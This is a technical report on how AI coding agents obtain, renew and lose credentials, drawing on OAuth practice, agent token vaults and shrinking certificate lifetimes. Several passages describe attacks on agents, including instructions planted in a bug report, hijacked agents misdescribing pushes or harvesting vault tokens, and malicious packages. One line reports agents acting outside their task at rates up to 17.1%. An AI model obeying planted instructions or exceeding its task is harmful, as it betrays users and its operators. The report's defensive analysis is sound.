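Coding agents, like the build services, are exposed to malicious packages. In October, GitHub (2026) introduced a firewall that checks the packages downloaded by both runners and coding agents. Bloom, which sells protection against malicious packages, estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, according to Adebayo. Bloom also says it stopped one customer's agent from installing a package affected by the flaw it had found.

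npm has made installation safer for both. Since version 12, it no longer runs packages' installation scripts unless the user allows them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains. This doesn't protect an agent that goes on to run the program it is fixing. The malicious AsyncAPI code, for example, ran when a program loaded the package, so Microsoft found that blocking installation scripts was ineffective.

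The main difference between a build job and a coding agent is that people write the job's steps in advance, while the agent chooses its steps as it works. People can put the tests in a job that can only read the code, and the release in another job that never runs a stranger's changes. GitHub can then set each job's permissions before it starts. An agent may read a stranger's bug report, install a package, run the tests and push a change, all in one session.

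*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the security of the systems in which AI agents run. One found that agents took harmless actions outside their task at rates of up to 17.1%. None of the access-control papers in the review addresses this behaviour, but one describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent a separate permission for each part of a task and withdraws it when that part is finished. This is the closest equivalent to a job token. A build's workflow file sets in advance where each part begins and ends, but for an agent's task something has to decide this.

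Many agents also run on a developer's laptop instead of a temporary machine, so they may have access to credentials unrelated to the task. Rashidi describes a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that let a malicious repository steal data, including Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed that the repository was trustworthy. On a new runner, the same flaw could have exposed only the credentials given to the job.

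Build jobs also end sooner than some agents' tasks. For jobs longer than 24 hours, GitHub recommends a personal access token or another authentication method, but a personal access token can be the kind of long-lived key that the job token replaced.

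## How can an agent work for days on credentials that last minutes?

A coding agent that works for six hours on 15-minute access tokens needs 24 of them in a row, and the developer who started it may be asleep for most of that time. If a renewal fails, the agent stops partway through its work, perhaps with half its changes pushed. But anything that lets the agent always renew its tokens is itself a long-lived credential, and a thief who gets it can keep getting new tokens, however short-lived each one is.

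tianpan.co's *Your OAuth Tokens Expire Mid-Task* (2026) describes a typical failure. An agent has been running for 40 minutes when a server refuses step 27 of 40. The team had written code to renew tokens, but the agent's tools didn't use the component that contained it. In *Cursor does not refresh OAuth access tokens for MCP Servers*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that renewal succeeded every five minutes while the tools kept sending the expired token. Developers can easily miss such faults. Scalekit's *Why Long-horizon Agents on Claude Fable 5 Break Your OAuth Tokens* points out that a 20-minute demonstration ends before the token does, whereas a task lasting days is certain to outlive it.

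The possible solutions differ mainly in what stays valid for the whole task:

| Method | What outlives the access token | When the user has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh token | The refresh token or its latest replacement | At the start |
| Workload identity | The program's registration with the identity issuer | Never |
| Renewal with a fixed limit | The broker's record of the task | At the start and after the limit |
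| Approval by phone | The user's registered phone | At each approval |
| Transaction token | Whatever authorizes each new call | Depends on that authorization |

### Refresh tokens that change with every use

With refresh token rotation, the authorization server issues a new refresh token at every renewal and invalidates the old one. It also records which tokens belong together, so if a thief copies a refresh token from the agent's machine and both the thief and the agent use it, the second use reveals the theft.

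1. The thief presents *R*₁ and receives an access token and a new refresh token, *R*₂.
2. The agent's host program, which still has *R*₁, presents it at its next renewal.
3. The server sees that someone has already used *R*₁. It cannot tell which of the two is the thief, so it revokes *R*₂.
4. Neither can renew again, and the user has to approve the agent's access afresh.

If the host program renews first, the thief's later attempt to renew triggers the same response. The IETF's security guidance for OAuth accepts this disruption to the legitimate program because it stops the attack. An agent interrupted overnight may get nothing more done before morning.

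If a thief uses a stolen refresh token first, the theft is detected only when the host program next tries to renew. If the program renews every 15 minutes, the thief can keep renewing for at most 15 minutes, and the last access token works for up to 15 more. But if the agent waits three days for a code review and makes no requests, the thief can keep renewing for three days. The host program should therefore revoke its refresh token before a long wait, if it can get a new approval afterwards.

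Rotation also causes false alarms. If two of an agent's tool calls both present *R*₁ after the token expires, the server sees the same pattern as in a theft. Scalekit argues that sub-agents make this routine, because many of them use one user's credential at once. A lost network reply can also cause a false alarm, because the program never receives *R*₂ and tries *R*₁ again. Some login services accept *R*₁ for a short grace period to allow such retries, but a thief can also use it during that period.

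OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* avoids the race by restricting each credential file to one machine or one sequence of jobs. If another job rotates the token first, someone may have to log in again. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude* describes a related bug in Claude Code, since fixed, that lost refresh tokens when several servers' tokens were renewed at once. The safest arrangement is for one process to renew all the tokens and give access tokens to the others.

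The IETF requires refresh tokens to be either rotated or sender-constrained for programs that have no credentials of their own, such as an assistant on a laptop. A sender-constrained refresh token doesn't have to change at each use, so it avoids the race. A thief can't use the stolen token without also copying or using the private key it is bound to.

### Renewal through workload identity

A program with a workload identity doesn't need a refresh token. When its access token is about to expire, it proves again where and how it is running, and the issuer gives it a new one. Renewal works until the program stops or an administrator deletes its registration, even if nobody wants the task done anymore. Workload identity therefore suits access that belongs to the company, such as reading its crash logs, better than access that a user has lent to the agent.

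AWS's *Methods to assume a role* says that Amazon's computing services supply programs with temporary credentials and renew them automatically. The services do this only for credentials with the role's full permissions. To narrow those permissions with a session policy, the program has to use its credentials to assume the role again. AWS calls this role chaining and limits the resulting credentials to one hour. It rejects requests for a longer session instead of granting a shorter one.

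GitLab's *Limit UploadARN session duration to 1 hour* describes build jobs that couldn't upload their files if their timeout was more than an hour, apparently because GitLab's software requested credentials for the whole timeout. The fix was to request credentials for an hour at most. Spacelift's *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs* recommends avoiding the limit by having the machine that does the work assume the role directly, rather than through Spacelift's own role. The credentials can then last up to 12 hours.

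The longer session is usually the worse choice for an agent. The one-hour limit applies to each credential, not to the task, so a broker can request a new narrow credential every hour until the task ends. Each request is also a chance to check whether the task should continue.

### A limit on renewal

*AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance article, proposes tokens that last five minutes by default and that the agent can renew a limited number of times. Renewal can keep or narrow a token's scope but not widen it. If the agent discovers in hour four that it needs another folder, it has to make a new request, which the broker judges separately. Renewal can therefore be automatic without expanding the agent's access.

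Limiting the number of renewals is a poor way to limit time, however. An agent that renews five-minute tokens as they expire needs 71 renewals to work for six hours. If it renews each token halfway through its life, as a cautious program might, each renewal adds only two and a half minutes, and 71 renewals last only about three hours. A fixed end time avoids this problem because renewing early doesn't change it.

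The end time also limits the damage from an unnoticed theft. A thief who can renew the agent's tokens loses access at midnight if that is the end time in the task's record, but could keep it for up to 90 days if the operator set a 90-day limit to be safe.

### Asking a user who is away

*Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* (Fernandez, 2021) describes the CIBA standard, which lets a program request approval when the user has no browser window open. For example, once the coding agent has finished its fix, it could use CIBA to request permission to push it.

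1. The host program sends the authorization server a request that identifies the developer and the access it wants.
2. The server replies at once with an identifier for the request and sends a prompt to the developer's phone.
3. The developer logs in on the phone and approves or refuses.
4. After an approval, the host program gets an access token and sometimes a refresh token.

The program can get the answer by asking repeatedly ("poll"), by waiting for a notice and then fetching the tokens ("ping"), or by having the server deliver the tokens ("push"). In a sample exchange from the login software Authrim, the request expires after 300 seconds. The program may ask every five seconds, and the server replies "authorization_pending" until the developer acts. The developer is unlikely to respond within five minutes at two in the morning, so the host program can request a longer expiry, or save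 the agent's work and ask again in the morning. The agent doesn't need a valid credential while it waits.

Authrim lets the program attach a message of up to 140 characters for the user. The host program should write this message from the actual request, because a hijacked agent could describe a push to `billing` as routine log access. In Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA)*, the authorization server, not the agent, chooses how to reach the user's device.

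Otsuka and colleagues object that CIBA cannot keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make. They are right if the user has to approve every renewal. With 15-minute tokens, the six-hour task would produce 24 prompts, and most people would soon approve them without reading them. One prompt before the agent pushes its fix is much more practical.

### Transaction tokens

An agent's request to one company service often sets off calls to several others. If the services all pass along the agent's access token, any of them can misuse it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes replacing the access token at the company's boundary.

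1. The agent calls the company's gateway with its access token.
2. The gateway sends the token and the details of the request to a transaction token service.
3. That service returns a signed token stating the user, the purpose and the details that must not change. The sample token is for buying 100 Microsoft shares and lasts six minutes.
4. Each internal service checks the token and passes it on unaltered.

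A compromised internal service can't change the order to 1,000 shares, because the signature would no longer match. But it might be able to submit the same order twice, because the tokens don't resist replay, as Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge. As with DPoP proofs, servers can reliably catch the repeat only if they share a record of the numbers already used.

Transaction tokens come without refresh tokens, and even a batch job gets a short-lived transaction token for each call. This keeps internal services from holding long-lived authority, but the agent still needs a way to renew its own access. For scheduled work, an internal service can request a transaction token on a user's behalf by presenting a statement it signs itself. The token service then has to check separately whether the user still consents.

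The proposal was still a draft in August 2026, and it works only inside one organisation's systems, so GitHub wouldn't accept its tokens. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends the proposal to tasks that pass between agents. At each handover, the token service issues a replacement token with new details about the agent but the same user and actor.

### Six hours on one bug

Suppose a developer asks the coding agent at 18:00 to fix the wrong invoice totals, then goes home. The broker records who asked, what the agent may use, and that the task ends at midnight. Apart from access to the language model, the agent needs the following:

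| Time | Work | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00–18:40 | Read the bug report, crash logs and code | From 18:00: a 15-minute bug tracker token in the developer's name, renewed twice; one-hour credentials to read `crash-logs` and `billing` |
| 18:40–20:40 | Query the invoices | From 18:40: a one-hour database password, with its lease renewed at 19:30 and 20:20 |
| 20:40–23:00 | Write the fix and test it on sample data | None |
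| 23:00–23:40 | Push the fix and propose it for review | From 23:00: a one-hour GitHub token that can change `billing` |
| 23:40–24:00 | Update the bug report | From 23:40: a new tracker token, renewed once |

The agent can't change `billing` until 23:00, so instructions planted in the bug report can't make it push anything before then. It also spends more than two hours with no access to outside data.

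If the developer withdraws consent at 20:10, the authorization server revokes the refresh token for the bug tracker. The tracker, AWS and GitHub credentials have already expired, and the database password works until 20:30 unless the broker cancels it sooner. A six-hour AWS credential obtained at 18:00 would have stayed valid for almost four hours after the withdrawal, although AWS would have refused to issue one for a chained role.

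The bigger danger is that at 23:00 the broker will issue the GitHub token and the agent will push the fix, if the broker hasn't been notified of the withdrawal. The broker gets GitHub tokens with the company's own app key, which doesn't depend on the developer's consent. It therefore has to check that consent before every issue and renewal, or receive a notice when it changes.

Someone also has to stop the agent's process, which still has copies of the logs and invoices. If the withdrawal had come at 23:05, the agent might have left a pushed branch with no explanation. An operator can clean that up with a separate credential, which is safer than letting the agent keep its own until it finishes.

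### The 21,666 surplus hours

In Artis's example, 100 agents finish tasks in two minutes but hold 15-minute tokens, "across 1,000 daily cycles". Each token stays valid 13 minutes longer than needed, which adds up to 21,666 hours a day (100 × 1,000 × 13 minutes).

An agent can't complete 1,000 two-minute tasks in a day, because a day has room for only 720. The corrected figure is

100 × 720 × 13 / 60 = 15,600 hours.

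If the 1,000 cycles are the total for all the agents, the figure is only 217 hours.

Artis's unit, "agent-hours", is also misleading, because 100 agents have only 2,400 hours a day between them. The calculation counts token-hours. About 750 tokens are valid at any moment and 100 are in use, so 650 are surplus, and 650 × 24 gives the same 15,600. Artis says task-scoped tokens would bring the surplus close to zero, but the proposed five-minute default would still leave 3,600 token-hours unless the broker cancelled each token when its task ended.

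The number indicates how many leftover tokens someone might find in a log or in memory, but not how likely a theft is, what the tokens allow or whether a thief could use them. Bad practice can also lower it. If each agent used one token for seven tasks in a row, the surplus would fall to about 171 hours, but every token would need the permissions for all seven. One permanent key shared by 100 constantly busy agents would have no surplus.

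### Choosing a lifetime

How long an agent can keep renewing its credentials should depend on the length of the task, while each token's lifetime should depend on how much harm a thief could do with it. A token that can delete invoices should expire sooner than one that reads crash logs, even within the same task. AWS and GitHub limit the choice of lifetime by imposing minimum or fixed values.

A token should also outlast any group of requests that would do harm if interrupted. The host program can check the remaining time before starting such a group and renew the token first if too little remains. Renewing a token about halfway through its lifetime leaves time to retry if the renewal fails. According to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*, Claude Code used to renew five-minute tokens before every request, and now uses short-lived tokens for half their lifetime before renewing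 them.

Refresh tokens also need a limit on idle time, which the IETF recommends without suggesting a figure. The limit has to be longer than the agent's longest expected wait, or the agent will lose access while it waits for a reviewer. Operators can also get around the limit, as in OpenAI's guide, which includes a weekly job that asks Codex to reply "OK" just to keep its login fresh. A fixed end date prevents this, but someone has to know about the date in advance. Since November 2026, Claude Code has reported when a stored login will end and warned users of unattended runs from ten days before, according to Anthropic (2026).

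Specialists disagree about how long credentials should last. Artis's default is five minutes, while Arcade, which works on agents' access to tools, describes 15 minutes to an hour as usual. OpenAI recommends an API key for most automated Codex jobs, which avoids the problems of rotation but means using a long-lived credential again.

Okta, which sells identity software, wants to replace "arbitrary time limits" with revocation tied to events. It gives the example of an agent that reads customer data on day 45, although its task ended on day 10 and the responsible employee left on day 30. A 90-day token allows this, and revoking it on day 10 would prevent it. But revocation works only if something reports that the task has ended and every service acts on the report. If the agent instead used one-hour tokens that could not be renewed after day 10, a missed report would give it at most one extra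 hour of access.

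## What do commercial identity services for agents do?

An agent that manages a calendar while its user is away needs a refresh token for that calendar, and someone has to store it. Several companies sell token vaults, services that store users' refresh tokens and use them to get access tokens, which they give to agents.

With most vaults, the user approves the agent's access once, on the website of the service that holds the data, and the vault keeps the resulting refresh token. When the agent needs access, it proves to the vault which agent it is and which user it is working for. The vault then returns an access token or calls the service itself.

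### How an agent gets into a Google calendar

Amazon's agent-hosting service AgentCore includes a vault called AgentCore Identity. AWS's *Securing AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* gives the example of an agent that schedules meetings in a user's Google calendar. The developer first registers the application with Google and gives AgentCore the client ID and secret that Google issues. AgentCore creates a workload identity for each agent it hosts, but developers of agents hosted elsewhere create one themselves.

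1. The user signs in to a web application through Cognito, Amazon's login service, and asks for a meeting. The application sends the request to AgentCore with the user's access token, which lasts an hour by default.
2. AgentCore checks the token's signature, issuer and expiry time, then exchanges it for a workload access token. The new token stands for both the agent and the user, and works only at AgentCore's own services.
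3. The agent presents the workload token to the vault and requests a Google token with the scope `calendar.events`.
4. The vault has no such token yet, so it returns a link. The user opens the link, logs in to Google and approves.
5. The application confirms that the person who approved is the person who asked. AgentCore then gets the Google token and stores it under that agent and that user.
6. The agent repeats its request, receives the Google access token and creates the meeting.

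For the next meeting, the agent can get the stored token without another approval.

The confirmation prevents a mix-up that AWS's *OAuth 2.0 authorization URL session binding* describes. If a user forwards the approval link to a colleague and the colleague approves, the user's agent could get access to the colleague's calendar. AWS presents this as an accident, but an attacker could also send the link on purpose. Each link works for only 10 minutes. The customer's application has to do the checking, so the protection is lost if the application automatically confirms every approval.

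AgentCore also accepts a plain user ID in place of the user's signed token. AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* warns that AgentCore doesn't verify this ID, so a program with permission to send it can submit any user's ID. AWS recommends signed tokens for production. Alibaba Cloud's *Obtain a workload access token* describes the same two options in a similar service and calls the unverified ID less secure.

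AWS's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when the Google token expires. One page implies that the user must approve again, while another says that the agent can use a stored refresh token to get a new Google token. Both can happen, because Google issues a refresh token only to programs that request offline access. If a developer forgets to request it, the agent may need the user's approval again after an hour.

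According to AWS's *GetResourceOauth2Token*, the vault's reply contains the access token but not its expiry time. AWS describes an agent retrieving an expired token and renewing it only after the other service rejects the token. A host program therefore can't easily follow the advice to check a token's remaining time before starting a group of requests that it shouldn't interrupt.

AWS's sample code for reading Google Drive also prints the access token. AgentCore logs the output of hosted agents, so a developer who deploys the sample unchanged would probably write users' tokens to the log.

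### Exchanging the user's login for a token

A newer method, On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange, avoids storing a refresh token for each user. AWS announced support for it on 30 April 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange*. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* works through an example of a sales employee asking an agent for a list of deals in Salesforce.

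AgentCore sends Salesforce proof of who the employee is. Salesforce checks it against Cognito, finds the matching Salesforce user and returns an access token for that person. The employee sees no approval page. Salesforce then applies its usual sharing rules, so a hijacked agent can't use the token to open records the employee couldn't.

The company must prepare Salesforce for this by registering Cognito as a login provider, adding code that matches users, and giving each user the right identifier. The resulting token reflects the employee's permissions, which can be much broader than the task needs. AWS's sample requests an empty list of scopes, so the request doesn't limit the agent to reading deals. If Salesforce's settings let the employee edit records through this application, a hijacked agent could edit them too.

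Okta's cross-app access also uses the employee's existing login. For example, a company's employees might log in to both an agent and a project tracker through Okta. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes the underlying protocol, which was still an IETF draft in May.

1. The agent asks Okta for access to the tracker in the employee's name.
2. Okta checks the company's rules and returns a short-lived signed statement that this employee, through this agent, may use the tracker.
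3. The agent presents the statement to the tracker's own authorization server, which issues an access token.

Administrators decide in advance which agents may connect to which applications, so employees no longer have to approve each connection. Auth0, which Okta owns, says this improves both security and convenience. Administrators do get a single list of connections, which they lack when employees approve tools one by one, as at Vercel. But employees may not know that an agent can act in their name.

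The tracker also has to support the protocol. WorkOS, which sells login software to application makers, points out that Okta can't do this for them. Each application has to accept the statements and issue its own tokens, so it still decides how long the tokens last and what they allow.

### The main services compared

Auth0's Token Vault stores one set of tokens for each service that a user connects. According to Auth0's *Refresh token exchange with Token Vault*, an application gets a Google access token by presenting an Auth0 refresh token. The application therefore still holds a long-lived credential, but only one per user instead of one per connected service. Someone who stole the refresh token would also need the application's client credentials to use it.

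Microsoft and Google give agents their own identities. Microsoft Entra Agent ID creates agents from a template called a blueprint, which holds the credential used to get tokens for them. Google Cloud gives each agent on its hosting platform a SPIFFE identity and, by default, ties the agent's Google access tokens to its certificate. These tokens are therefore sender-constrained, unlike the bearer tokens that AgentCore's vault provides for Google Calendar.

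Descope, an independent vendor, supports cross-app access. It also lets an agent exchange the signed token from its cloud provider for a scoped Descope token, so the agent doesn't need a long-lived secret. Descope's *Workload Identity* describes this exchange, which is shown in the table.

| Service | What it stores | What the agent receives | Lifetime | Finest limit | How to cut off access | Release |
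|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore Identity | Users' access and refresh tokens, client secrets, API keys | The other service's access token or API key | Set by the other service; about 1 hour for Google tokens | The other service's scopes | Deny the agent use of the vault; withdraw approval at the other service | General release October 2025 |
| Auth0 Token Vault | Users' access and refresh tokens | The other service's access token | Set by the other service | The other service's scopes | Delete the stored tokens; withdraw approval at the other service | 2025 |
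| Okta cross-app access | Connection rules and the agent's public key | A signed statement, then the other service's access token | Set by the other service | The other service's scopes | Remove the connection | Announced 2025 |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The blueprint's credential | A Microsoft access token | About 1 hour by default | Permissions granted to the agent or lent by the user | Disable the agent's identity | Preview 2025 |
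| Google Cloud agent identity | The agent's identity and roles | A Google access token tied to a certificate | About 1 hour | The agent's roles | Remove the roles | Preview 2025 |
| Descope workload exchange | Rules for trusting cloud identities | A Descope access token | Set in Descope | Scopes defined in Descope | Withdraw the trust rule | 2025 |

Most of these measures only stop an agent from getting new tokens, so a token it already has may still work until it expires. In an emergency, withdrawing the calendar agent's approval at Google is better, because it cancels the refresh token too.

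### What a vault changes and what it leaves alone

The clearest benefit is that developers no longer need to put users' tokens and client secrets in code or settings files, the source of many of the leaked keys in GitGuardian's surveys. The vault also records requests for credentials. AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity* says that the service logs all operations in detail, so an investigator can see which agent requested a token and for which user. An administrator can block one agent from one provider without changing the agent's code.

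A vault can't make a scope narrower than the receiving service allows. Google's `calendar.events` scope lets its holder change or delete events on all the user's calendars, although the agent in AWS's example only needs to add one meeting. A tighter limit requires a broker that inspects each request, like He and Yu's. agentgateway's *Cross App Access (ID-JAG)* describes a gateway that calls other services in the user's name and could make such checks.

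The long-lived credentials also still exist. The vault holds the refresh tokens, and for a service that accepts only API keys, AgentCore stores the key and gives it to the agent's code on request. A hijacked agent that can run code could copy that key, which would work until someone replaced it. The vault improves how the key is stored but doesn't shorten its life. Since June 2026, customers have been able to keep such keys in their own AWS Secrets Manager account and set up automatic rotation there, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now allows you to bring your own secrets* (2026).

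The agent still needs a "secret zero", a credential to reach the vault. AgentCore supplies one to agents it hosts, but Descope objects that agents hosted elsewhere need AWS credentials to use the service. Descope competes with Amazon, but its objection is fair for an agent on a laptop, where the developer may resort to storing a permanent AWS key in a settings file.

Okta's integration with AgentCore has a similar starting secret. In Okta's *Secure an imported Amazon Bedrock AgentCore agent*, the agent proves its identity with signed statements that expire after five minutes. The private key it signs them with has no such limit, and the developer has to protect it.

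### One vault, many users' tokens

If 500 employees each connect four services to a company's agents, the vault holds 2,000 refresh tokens. An attacker who hijacks one agent while it works for one employee can reach at most that employee's four services, but reading the whole vault would give the attacker all 2,000 tokens. Salesloft Drift and Context.ai both kept stores of this kind, and attackers stole tokens from both.

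Vendors first protect stored credentials by encrypting them. According to AWS's *Data encryption*, AgentCore encrypts each vault by default with a key that AWS owns, but customers can use a key they manage instead. Metorial, an independent broker, offers a similar option for its vault and logs every use of a secret protected this way, according to its *Bring your own KMS keys* (2026). A customer who manages the key can disable it in an emergency, which makes the vault unreadable but also stops every agent that depends on the vault.

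Encryption protects tokens from someone who copies the vault's stored data, but not from someone who makes requests that the vault accepts, because the vault decrypts the token for them. AWS's main protection against such requests is to bind each credential to the agent and user that originally obtained it. Its *AgentCore Identity terminology* states that only that agent and user can retrieve the credential, and AgentCore checks every request separately, including those from other parts of the same system.

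The binding is only as reliable as the proof of the user's identity. If a company identifies its users by plain ID, an intruder with permission to request workload tokens for any ID could request one for each user. For agents created before 13 October 2025, AWS requires this permission in the agent's own role, limited to that agent's identity. If such an agent is hijacked and can run code, it could probably request its other users' tokens. Newer agents don't need the permission, because an AWS service role gets workload tokens for them. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* report that AWS changed that role's permissions in November 2026 to cover all resources.

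The most useful addition for this risk is signed client authentication, which AgentCore began to support in July 2026. AgentCore proves the application's identity with a private key that never leaves Amazon's key management service, instead of a client secret that a thief could copy along with the refresh tokens. Someone who copied the refresh tokens couldn't use them elsewhere without also getting the key management service to sign. The receiving service has to support this method, so some tokens in a vault may still depend on a client secret.

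Token exchange and cross-app access reduce the number of stored credentials because they don't need a refresh token for every user and service. But they also give the identity provider more power. An intruder who can make the provider sign statements could access every connected application as any employee, much as Storm-0558 did with a key stolen from Microsoft.

AWS's SOC 1, 2 and 3 reports have covered AgentCore since June 2026. In these reports, outside auditors assess whether a company's controls meet set criteria. The reports are independent evidence that AWS follows its procedures, but the auditors don't try to break into the vault. Security researchers have attacked agents running on AgentCore, which tests how much an agent can access more than how well the vault protects its contents.

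AWS lists reduced security risk among AgentCore Identity's benefits but gives no figures for incidents or exposure. Customers could measure some of the effect by counting the working long-lived keys in their code and settings files before and after adopting a vault. The count would also need to include the refresh tokens and API keys inside the vault, because otherwise moving a key there would look the same as getting rid of it.

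## What does frequent renewal cost, and what breaks when it fails?

Unlike a permanent API key, a short-lived credential needs something to replace it before it expires, or the agent that depends on it stops. Figures on how often this happens to AI agents are scarce. Websites provide much better evidence, because issuers and browser makers have been shortening certificate lifetimes in public for years. A browser checks a site's certificate before it opens an encrypted connection, and warns the user if the certificate has expired. The first industry rules let certificates last 60 months, but the limit is now 200 days.

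### From 398 days to 47

In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules, approved the current schedule for shortening certificate lifetimes. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029 (Zorz, 2026, *IT bosses are confident they've found the certificates they don't know about*). The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favour, five abstentions and no votes against. Apple, which proposed the change, voted for it, as did Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

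The ballot's main argument is that a certificate records what was true on the day it was issued. A company that sells its domain name may still hold a certificate that lets it impersonate the new owner, and issuers sometimes make mistakes. A shorter lifetime ends both problems sooner, even if nobody notices them. According to the ballot, revocation is too unreliable to do this alone, partly because issuers don't always revoke certificates when they should. Shorter lifetimes would also make it easier to abandon a cryptographic method that turns out to be weak.

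Issuers already have to revoke some faulty certificates within 24 hours, so in principle every website should be able to replace its certificate in a day. According to the ballot, though, many websites have never worked this way.

The Taiwanese issuer TWCA abstained. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes it as calling the move from 100 days to 47 "too drastic" and warning that sites unable to automate renewal might abandon encryption. Those sites would have some reason to, because browsers show only a small notice in the address bar for an unencrypted site but a full-page warning for an expired certificate. Similarly, a developer who gets tired of an agent's failed renewals might go back to a permanent key.

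Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates automatically, has gone much further, offering certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days (ISRG, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). They are optional, and Let's Encrypt says it has no plan to make them the default (Help Net Security, *Let’s Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*). Its standard certificates will shorten from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 (Between the Clouds Newsletter, *Be sure to check your certificate automation. Here’s how*, 2026). Very short lifetimes may not stay optional, because Apple plans a seven-day cap for the new certificates meant to withstand quantum computers, according to Ristić's *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (2026).

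### The renewal arithmetic

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 certificates with a lifetime of *L* days and renews each one when two thirds of its lifetime has passed. The number of renewals a year is

1,000 × 365 / (2*L*/3) = 547,500 / *L*.

If a renewal fails, operators have the remaining third of the credential's lifetime to fix it. The last column assumes that each renewal would take a person 15 minutes.

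| Lifetime | Renewals a year | Renewals a day | Time to repair a failure | Hours of manual work a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 1,376 | 4 | 133 days | 344 |
| 200 days | 2,738 | 8 | 67 days | 684 |
| 47 days | 11,649 | 32 | 16 days | 2,912 |
| 6 days | 91,250 | 250 | 2 days | 22,813 |

If each person works 1,800 hours a year, renewing 47-day certificates would take between one and two full-time staff, and renewing six-day certificates would take almost thirteen. Mistakes would be a bigger problem than wages. If staff forgot or botched one renewal in 200, they would make about 7 mistakes a year with 398-day certificates, 58 with 47-day ones and 456 with six-day ones. They would also have much less time to notice each mistake with the shorter-lived certificates.

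The number of renewals matters much less to a program. If 1,000 agents ran around the clock on 15-minute tokens and renewed each token after ten minutes, they would make about 53 million renewals a year, or fewer than two a second. The broker described by He and Yu could handle 240 AWS requests a second. Volume is a bigger problem when the issuer must store a record of each credential, as with Vault's lease explosions.

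Frequent renewal also reveals broken automation sooner. Suppose a new firewall rule blocks the renewal program the day after a successful renewal. With a 398-day certificate, the program doesn't try again for almost nine months, by which time nobody may remember the rule, but with a six-day certificate it fails within three days.

But the organisation then has only two days to repair it. Ristić, who favours short lifetimes, similarly notes that renewing a seven-day certificate on the fourth day leaves three days for repairs, or about one if the problem starts at a weekend. An organisation therefore needs an alarm for the first failed renewal and someone to respond to it, even at weekends.

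This alarm needs more than the renewal program's own log, because a renewal can succeed while visitors still get the old certificate. 12happy's *Certificate renewed but still expired?* (2026) lists ways this can happen. The web server may keep the old certificate in memory until someone reloads the server, a load balancer may have its own copy, or one of several servers may have missed the update. Commenters suspected a fault of this kind when British Airways' in-flight Wi-Fi failed on 30 November 2026, reportedly because of an expired certificate, but the cause is unknown. A monitor can catch these faults by checking from outside which certificate each server presents. The Cursor user whose tools kept sending an expired token after each successful renewal had much the same problem, so a monitor for agents should check the token the tools actually send.

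### After the 200-day limit

Zorz reports on a survey of 500 senior IT and security leaders that the certificate issuer Sectigo commissioned in July 2026. About 40% called themselves very prepared for monthly renewals because they already had automation. However, only 4% automated more than 90% of their renewals, and about 61% automated half or fewer. The share with a complete inventory of their public certificates rose from 28% to 62% in a year, and 73% planned more automation because of the shorter lifetimes. This suggests the move to shorter lifetimes is pushing organisations in the intended direction, though from a low starting point.

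In the same survey, 61% had had a certificate-related outage or incident in the past 12 months. *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 34% of companies surveyed by DigiCert, another issuer, had suffered an outage from an expired certificate. Nearly one in four respondents put the cost of their worst certificate incident above $250,000. Both issuers sell software that automates renewal, so they benefit from such figures.

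The Sectigo survey came too early to show whether the new limit has caused more outages. A 200-day certificate issued on 15 March 2026 lasts until 1 October. DigiCert capped its certificates at 199 days on 24 February, and the first of those expired in September. The outages people reported in July therefore happened mostly under the old limit. The later cuts to 100 and 47 days will be a harder test of renewal.

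On 17 October 2026, the mail certificate of No-IP, an internet address service, expired, and email programs showed warnings or couldn't send and receive messages (Pingoru, *SSL certificate errors on mail.noip.com*, 2026). Five days later, the messaging platform PubNub reported connection trouble after an error in updating its certificates (Pingoru, *Certificate Issue Causing Potential Connection Issues*, 2026). Neither company's notice mentions the certificate's lifetime, so these failures can't be attributed to the new limit either.

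The month's largest disruption came from revocation. GoDaddy revoked 404,607 certificates that broke policy rules, including some belonging to Gibraltar government websites (Ahmed, *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors*, 2026). One customer, Etail Solutions, said its certificate had not been compromised, but it still had to replace it quickly (Pingoru, *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked*, 2026). Automation would have helped here too. Ristić describes an addition to the standard renewal protocol that lets an issuer tell a customer's software to renew early. An organisation that renews every few days has also already practised the replacement it would need to make after a revocation.

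### What happens when a certificate expires

| Service | Date | What expired | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2 and other mobile networks | December 2018 | A certificate in Ericsson's network software | About a day at O2 | Up to 32 million users in the UK, and customers in other countries |
| Microsoft Teams | February 2020 | An authentication certificate | About three hours | A service with 20 million daily users |
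| Starlink | April 2023 | A ground station certificate | Several hours | Customers worldwide |
| Google Chromecast | March 2025 | A ten-year certificate for checking devices | Several days | Second-generation and audio models |
| No-IP | October 2026 | A mail server certificate | Not reported | Users of email programs; webmail still worked |

Smaller failures are harder to classify. In September 2025, the customer support software company Zendesk told customers about "Certificate Expired or Invalid" errors, which were still occurring more than four hours after its first notice. It received 29 support tickets (Zendesk, 2025).

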